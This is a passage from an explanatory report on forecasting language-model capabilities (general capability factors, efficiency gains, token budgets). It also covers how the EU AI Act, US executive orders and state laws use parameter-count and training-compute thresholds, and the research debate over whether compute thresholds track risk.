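Forecasters have therefore looked for better predictors. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed one based on the observation that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. From a table of models and their benchmark scores, they calculated the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This general factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in the table, so forecasters can use it to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others.

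Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this general factor with other predictors, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. When testing how well the general factor predicted a benchmark, they calculated the factor without that benchmark.

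The general factor had a typical error (root mean square) of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 for ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, 10.2 for training compute, and 14.6 for release date. Pimpale and colleagues did not test parameter count as a predictor. They used it only to adjust the training compute of overtrained models, which they reduced to the least compute that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla law.

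The general factor has the lowest error, but one can calculate it only for a model that already exists and has taken other tests. To forecast future models, Pimpale and colleagues first had to predict the factor, or the Chatbot Arena rating, from training compute or release date. They then tested the whole chain on models that were the best of their time. The errors are again in percentage points:

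| Method | From training compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the benchmark directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Predict the Chatbot Arena rating first | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Predict the general factor first | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the worst predictor for models in general, because companies release weak and strong models at the same time. For the best models, it did better than compute in both two-step methods, probably because a later date reflects better training methods as well as more compute. The tests included few such models, so small differences mean little. Forecasts from dates also can't show what would happen if developers stopped increasing compute, because they assume that whatever has driven the trend will continue.

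Training compute was no longer public for most leading models, so Pimpale and colleagues based their own forecast on release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available set-up. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a little below the 87% forecast.

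### Sixfold efficiency gains each year

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly, using the method behind Epoch AI's index. They fitted one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the benchmark has a slope of 3, a model 0.55 units more capable scores 84%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

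To separate better methods from greater compute, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much compute helps when nothing else changes. They compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained in one way, and found on average that

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of methods

The last term rose by 0.297 units a year among the best models. Getting the same gain by increasing compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold each year.

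At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls 36-fold in two years, so a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take about 2.8 × 10²³. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would shrink from about 290 billion parameters to 48 billion. A forecaster who assumed that equal compute gives equal capability would miss a gain of 0.6 units, about the difference between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

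Forecasts based on parameter count alone can miss improvements that developers make without changing a model's size, such as training it on more text or improving its post-training. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, and a version of the same size trained to reason at length scored 145.3 in July.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family and the statistical error, Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year, or from no gain to 2,500-fold over two years. The rate may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, switching to an MoE design saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but three quarters at 10²⁵.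 A rate measured on the largest models would then overstate the gains for small ones.

One developer's disclosures suggest that the gains are real. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling law work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the article, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply in the thread notes that the largest may have used more.

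### One model at different token budgets

Reasoning models made forecasting harder in another way. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Such a model's capability depends partly on test-time compute, the computation it uses on a task after training.

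In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with different limits on the number of tokens they could use per task. It summarised the results on cybersecurity tasks using each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
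| --- | --- | --- |
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

Giving the first model 20 times as many tokens increased its horizon sixfold without changing its parameters. AISI had earlier found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months when every model had the lower token limit. At that pace, it would take about a year for better models to produce the same sixfold increase.

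A low token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs rises almost in proportion to the time a person would take. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a high limit. Among models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster with the higher limit than with the lower one, so the measured speed of progress depends on the limit the tester sets.

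That spending can be large. At $40 per million output tokens, the price Willison gives for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 2.5 million tokens cost at most $100 and 50 million at most $2,000. The real cost would be lower because much of what an agent processes is input, which is cheaper.

The tools around a model also affect its performance. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on it reached 62%. Some of the difference came from extra attempts and some from instructions written for that benchmark.

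Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget.

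## Parameter counts and their replacement by compute in law

Companies know a model's parameter count before they train it, so EU and US federal officials included a parameter-count test in their first rules for large models. But they tied the main duties to training compute, and newer US state laws leave out parameter count.

### Where lawmakers named parameters

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to Recital 98, models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as general enough if their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data themselves, as in next-token prediction. Recitals explain an EU law but impose no duties of their own, and this one treats size as only one possible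 sign of generality. The threshold was low from the start, since GPT-2 had passed a billion parameters in 2019.

The count appears again in the rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. Their providers must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below that line. Annex XIII lists seven criteria that it must consider:

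- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results and other evaluations
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex lists parameters first but attaches no figure or weight to them. It also doesn't specify whether an MoE model's idle experts count, so DeepSeek V4-Pro could be assessed as having either 1.6 trillion parameters or 49 billion.

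Parameter counts also matter for disclosure. According to a European Commission Q&A, providers must give companies that build on their models technical specifications that include the architecture and parameters. A provider that disputes a systemic-risk classification should also tell the Commission how many parameters the model has. Some developers may therefore have to give regulators or customers a parameter count that they do not publish.

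In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used both measures. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and abilities that could seriously threaten security. For reporting duties, the order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Illinois has since adopted the same compute threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

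The "tens of billions" of parameters test would have been awkward to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in total but only about 3 billion active ones, so it meets the test only if inactive parameters count.

### From a billion parameters to 10²³ FLOP

The recital was too imprecise for companies to tell whether the EU's rules covered them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out a more precise test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate either language or images or video from text.

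The Commission explains in paragraph 16 why it uses compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples, so it combines the recital's references to model size and amount of data into one number. The Commission could then set one threshold instead of two. It also considered compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", though it called compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

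The Commission describes 10²³ FLOP as about the amount of compute developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a dense model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after 16.7 trillion tokens, more than 800 times the number given by the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 2's smallest model has 7 billion parameters, seven times the recital's figure, but it trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and is below the threshold.

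No fixed conversion between parameters and compute is possible, because the answer depends on how long developers train their models. This table gives the size at which a dense model reaches each of the thresholds now used in law:

| Tokens per parameter | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (Chinchilla ratio) | 29 billion | 290 billion | 910 billion |
| 1,875 (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 3.0 billion | 30 billion | 94 billion |
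| 60,000 (0.6 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens) | 0.5 billion | 5.3 billion | 17 billion |

The last row looks extreme, but it comes from a real model in the guidelines' annex. The Commission based its figure on eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters, which it doesn't name. For six of them, all language models, it multiplied 6 by parameters and tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
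| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | yes |
| 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | yes |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | yes |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | yes |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | yes |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.75 × 10²³ | no |

The smallest model passes the test, but the largest, which has the same size and amount of training text as phi-3-mini, fails it. Phi-3-mini is a small Microsoft model that rivals PaLM on Epoch AI's index, so it is odd to exclude it if generality is what matters.

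For the other two models, the Commission estimated compute from the hours that chips spent on training, assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed. This method gives almost exactly 10²³ FLOP for an image generator and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model with a billion parameters. By the usual formula, the language model's compute would correspond to 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. The chips probably ran much slower than the Commission assumed, or the hours include work other than ordinary training.

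The choice of examples also affected the threshold. The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10²² FLOP and listed several models below 10²³ as examples. The Commission later dropped those models because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The final figure therefore reflects how long companies were training small models in about 2025, rather than how much training a small model needs to become general.

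The test only creates a starting assumption, which limits the harm from mistakes at this line. A speech-transcription model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train passes the test but isn't general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it does well. Conversely, a model below the line is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so phi-3-mini could still come under the rules. The guidelines also aren't binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

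### Which parameters count in an MoE model

More depends on the 10²⁵ line, and there the difference between total and active parameters can decide the outcome. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives two answers:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

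The first is a third of the EU's threshold, and the second is six times that threshold. The gap is even larger for the newer V4.1-Flash, whose total parameters would also put it above the American threshold.

Under the general rule in Annex A.2.2 of the guidelines, only the active parameters of an MoE model contribute to its training compute, although the annex doesn't mention MoE models. A provider multiplies the number of training passes by "the total number of operations performed in a full pass", and an expert that doesn't run performs no operations. The annex also gives the shortcut 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters means the total number, but only for "some dense large language models". Using the formula without that condition would give the wrong answer for nearly every large open-weight model of 2026.

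The guidelines also allow providers to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. This method can be used to check compute estimates for DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At their theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. They could not have done the 6 × 10²⁵ that the total parameter count implies, while 3.3 × 10²⁴ would have required only about a sixth of their peak speed.

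Counting operations also works for looped models. A model with a billion parameters that sends each token through its layers four times reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 4.2 trillion training tokens, instead of the 16.7 trillion it would need with a single pass. Under a parameter threshold, it would count the same as any other billion-parameter model.

The guidelines seem to contain a slip about when the shortcut is safe. A footnote allows it for dense models whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the footnote cites for the formula, compared the length of the input with the model's width rather than its parameter count. For GPT-3, the shortcut already misses half the arithmetic at about 147,000 tokens, but by the footnote's version it would start to fail only at around 2 trillion. A developer who followed the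 footnote while training on very long documents could report about half the true amount of compute, although the guidelines require providers to aim for an error of no more than 30%.

### What else goes into the total

The two EU thresholds use different definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing its parameters. To find out whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, they have to count nearly all the compute that improved its capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate training text that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer discarded some of that text.

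Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. If a developer has a model write ten solutions to each problem and trains on the best one, the writing takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 20 for each token kept, while training on that token takes only 6. Had DeepSeek produced about 9 trillion of V3's training tokens this way, using a model with as many active parameters as V3, the total would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP with no change in the parameter count or the amount of training text.

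Providers can leave out other work, such as safety tests, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models that score answers, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. Lower precision doesn't reduce the total, because the European Commission counts every operation equally. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers reports the same number of FLOP, even though it may spend less money and end up with a slightly weaker model, as the precision scaling laws suggest.

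All this makes compute harder to calculate than a parameter count, which anyone with the weights can read off. Outsiders usually can't check a compute figure, because it depends on unpublished training text and discarded samples. But like parameter count, compute can be estimated before training, because companies allocate it in advance. Providers must estimate their total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross 10²⁵ operations. They can then argue that their model isn't among the most advanced, but they have to prove it, and safeguards against misuse don't count in their favor.

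### Modified, pruned and distilled models

Regulators also have to decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility, since users of open-weight models often fine-tune, shrink and combine them. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

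The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of extra text takes more compute for a model with more parameters. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore catch small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 4.9 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are that large at present. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

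If the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The second threshold would allow only about 150 billion tokens of extra training on a model like DeepSeek-V3, a thirty-third of what the relative rule allows. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave the companies that build on its model with a lower limit.

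The rule works less well for compression, which can change a model a great deal with almost no training. Kimi K2's sharp drop on multiple-choice questions after losing half its experts could reasonably count as a significant change in generality. But removing experts uses no training compute by the Commission's definition, and neither does rounding a finished model to 4 bits, so a company that did either would normally not become a provider. Exempting these companies seems sensible in most cases, but the rule of thumb would also exempt a company whose pruning had harmed a model's safety behaviour. The underlying test of significant change could still apply in that case.

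A provider that compresses its own model normally doesn't create a new one. The European Commission regards everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model throughout its life, though it names distillation and quantization as techniques that make the boundaries between models hard to draw. A company's 16-bit model therefore has the same legal status as the 4-bit and pruned versions the company makes from it.

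Distilled models are harder to classify. A student model often has a large pretraining run of its own, which suggests that it is a new model, but it also depends on its teacher. Under the guidelines, a provider can leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the total compared with the 10²⁵ threshold. The provider must count the compute used to generate the teacher's text for the student, unless that text is publicly accessible. If the student starts from existing weights, the provider must also count the compute that produced them.

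Two small models of equal ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A developer could make one 8-billion-parameter model by pruning a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then restoring the lost performance. It could make another of the same size by training from random weights on 15 trillion tokens, with the large model as teacher. The pruned model's total includes the large model's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second model's own training used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and even if the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and processes every token once, that adds only 3 × 10²⁴. The second model stays below the threshold unless the Commission treats it as part of the same model as its teacher.

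### The EU thresholds after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but kept both the 10²⁵ presumption and the parameter criterion in Annex XIII. The main changes postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, added two prohibited practices and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments.

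The Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation, or add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Such a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

The exact wording mattered little in practice until 2 August 2026, when the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

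### California, New York and Illinois

American states adopted the revoked executive order's compute criterion but not its parameter criterion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York rewrote its RAISE Act along similar lines in 2026, and Illinois followed with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring both. A draft federal bill would extend the states' approach nationwide, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

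All three states add a test of company size. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that a smaller company can train a frontier model in Illinois and still avoid many of the law's heavier requirements.

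The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, uses the compute and revenue tests to assign different duties. Any frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. From 2028, only a large frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. A company with a 2-trillion-parameter model could be exempt from the audit because its revenue is too low, or from the whole law because its training compute is too low.

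The Illinois text defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, and requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering. This requirement does not depend on how many weights a model has.

The American states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's 10²⁵, and an MoE model can have a huge parameter count and still fall far below it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, would cross the EU's threshold after 16 trillion tokens of pretraining and the states' only after 160 trillion. Heavy reinforcement learning could bring it closer to the states' threshold, because the Illinois definition includes compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications.

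Illinois also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule in its definitions. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The addition is 22% of the original, so under the EU's guidelines the company would normally not become a provider. On a plain reading, Illinois counts both amounts, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations makes the result a frontier model. It is less clear whether the company counts as its developer. The text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which could refer to the total or only to the company's own share.

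South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also ties safety duties for the most powerful systems to the cumulative compute used to train them, and leaves the exact threshold to a government decree.

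## The dispute over training-compute thresholds

Training compute avoids two problems with parameter count. It rises with the length of a training run, so it doesn't understate a small model trained on a huge amount of text, and it doesn't count the idle experts of an MoE model. But like parameter count, it measures what a developer put into a model rather than what the model can do. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different models if one has better data or methods. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether laws should rely on such a measure, and the dispute reached the US Congress in autumn 2026.

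### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They reason that more compute lowers a model's loss, as the scaling laws describe, and that a lower loss usually comes with more abilities, some of which are dangerous if misused. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage. These are only tendencies, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk.

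Their other arguments are practical. A company can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold applies to rich developers and exempts small ones. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which also lowers the risk. Outsiders can check the figure too, because the chips' owner knows how long they ran. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at peak speed, so reaching 10²⁵ takes about 53,000 chip-weeks and reaching 10²⁶ takes about 530,000. Training takes more chip-weeks in practice because chips rarely run at their peak.

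A parameter count is as easy to measure as training compute and available as early, but it lacks compute's other advantages. A developer could get under a size limit by halving the number of parameters and training the model on twice as much text. The compute would be the same, the loss would barely change if the model was near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and a cloud company couldn't detect the switch from its records of chip use.

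Heim and Koessler propose that a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results, rather than the amount of compute, would then determine which safeguards the model needs. A law could require some precautions at the threshold itself, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

This arrangement corrects the mistake of flagging a harmless model, because the developer pays for some testing and can stop there. It doesn't correct the mistake of missing a dangerous model below the threshold, since nobody has to test that model unless another law requires it.

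### Does compute track risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects the second kind of mistake to become common. Better data, better fine-tuning and extra computation after training have made small models more capable, and Hooker calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model available at the time. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

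These comparisons use parameter count, so they exaggerate the case against compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon's training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Llama's 7.2 × 10²³. Compute still ranks the two models in the wrong order, but by a much smaller factor than parameter count does.

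Hooker separately objects to the thresholds themselves. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say what makes 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ the right number, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the US executive order justified its choice. Some harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorised private data, do grow with model size, but they already occur in models far below either threshold. No released model had crossed the executive order's threshold when Hooker wrote, so the order was a precaution against future models. Hooker wants governments to say which future risks they have in mind, especially when they have so few technical staff to deal with present ones.

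Hooker also warns that if a rule doesn't specify which operations to count, developers can arrange their work to keep the reported total low. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since closed some of these gaps by listing what providers must include in the total.

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that some of these problems are real, but think Hooker misdescribes the existing laws and overlooks what thresholds are for. Under those laws, crossing a threshold mainly led to reporting, testing and security duties, so the threshold didn't have to measure risk precisely. Better methods weaken the link between a fixed amount of compute and a given level of risk, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

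Hooker's argument about prediction still applies to a threshold used only as a filter, because regulators still have to choose its level. If it is too low, they have too many models to examine, and if it is too high, it becomes, in Hooker's word, "decorative". Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would use other measures alongside compute.

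Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ mainly on which measure can be applied first. Capability tests track risk better than compute does, but a company can't run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, and it won't know the number of users until after release. Heim and Koessler therefore have the stronger argument about starting with compute, but it shows only that compute is the most convenient first filter. Whether compute catches the right models is a separate question, and the evidence on that has become less favourable since 2024.

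### Three problems with adding up compute

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gave three reasons why total training compute was becoming a worse guide to capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the total described the process fairly well. Developers have since added other kinds of training.

Some of these improve a model far more per operation than pretraining does. The clearest case is the reinforcement learning and related training that produce reasoning models. The writers give these examples:

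| Change | Extra training compute, relative to pretraining | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to o1 (high setting) | probably under 10% | GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-4o to o1 (high setting) | probably under 10% | MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero, start to end of reinforcement learning | about 20% | AIME 2024 | 10% | 71% |

The first two rows involve guesswork, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute and o1 may not have started from GPT-4o. Some of o1's gain comes from the extra tokens it writes while answering. But the paper estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed GPT-4o's scores.

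A law that adds up all training compute treats operations spent on pretraining and on reasoning training as equal. Suppose one developer uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining alone, while another uses 5 × 10²⁵ on pretraining and 1 × 10²⁵ on reasoning training. Only the first developer's model crosses a threshold of 10²⁶, although the second developer's model could easily be better at mathematics.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They knew that later training could raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but it typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among ordinary models. Their advice is now outdated because reasoning training has grown so quickly. Epoch AI estimated that its compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to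 fivefold a year. That growth must slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget, but by then a rule that ignored it would miss most of the compute used. The EU and the American states have chosen to count this compute.

The second problem is that a model can benefit from compute used outside its own training run. Some of that compute goes into training a teacher model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Compute also goes into generating training data. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. For Kimi K2, models generated practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

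Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also need compute. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The US executive order left out all three sources of compute, and the EU's rules count only part of it.

Counting all the compute that contributed to a model would create a different distortion. If a company trained a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distilled ten small models from it, including the teacher's training would put all ten above the EU's threshold, however weak the smallest was, while excluding it can put all ten below. Neither total is much help in judging how capable each small model is, because researchers don't know how much a given amount of teacher compute adds to a distilled model's capability,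 or how that depends on the distilled model's other training.

The third problem is that a model can become more capable after training has finished, in ways that no rule for counting training compute can capture. A model with a code editor, a web browser or access to databases can do more than the same model without them. OpenAI's o3 scores considerably higher with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code turns a general model into a much stronger programmer. The AI Security Institute's tests showed that a larger token budget has a similar effect.

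The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers would still keep compute as one measure among several. Companies allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the strongest models will probably still come from the biggest spenders. Like Heim and Koessler, they want to use it to identify models for scrutiny, not to predict exactly what those models can do. Regulators could account for steady efficiency gains by updating the threshold from time to time. A changing mix of training methods is harder to handle, because the same total compute can then produce very different capabilities.

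### Fixed and moving thresholds

Even if compute picked out the right models today, a fixed threshold would cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated how many released models would exceed the EU threshold and the one then used in US policy.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
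| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided this training compute among models of different sizes the way developers had between 2017 and 2023.

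In those years, the models in each tenfold range of training compute used about ten times as much compute in total as the models in the range below. Each model in the higher range also used about ten times as much, so the two ranges contained similar numbers of models. A fixed threshold therefore covers more new models a year as the largest training runs grow. If developers release 15 models a year in each range, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers 15 new models a year when the largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 when it uses 10²⁷, and 45 when it uses 10²⁸.

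A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would cover 15 models in each of those years, a number an agency could plan its staffing around. Kumar and Manning's full forecast gives nearly the same result, with a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 and a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

A relative threshold has a disadvantage, because it rises whether or not the models below it are safe. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, so does the threshold. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold in a year. A model just under the new threshold could then be as capable as one trained a year earlier with 24 times the old threshold's compute. Companies would also need to know how much compute the largest run had used, which developers usually keep secret.

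Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the covered models pose little risk as a reason to raise it. They also see cheaper compute as a reason to raise it, because it brings smaller companies into scope and makes oversight more expensive. The choice depends partly on whether the regulator wants to cover a certain level of danger or only the leading models of the day. A relative threshold suits the second aim much better than the first.

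The forecasts only approximate the number of models that a law would cover. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, and didn't count models that other companies had modified. On the other hand, some models in the database aren't general-purpose, and some will never go on sale in Europe or the United States. Their projection also relies on outside estimates of training compute, which have been too high for at least one leading developer.

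### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models, including some frontier ones, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. According to backslashN's forum thread, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Omitting this newer kind of training therefore doesn't explain the low numbers. The total compute behind these models could still be higher if the numbers exclude compute used for teacher models and generated text.

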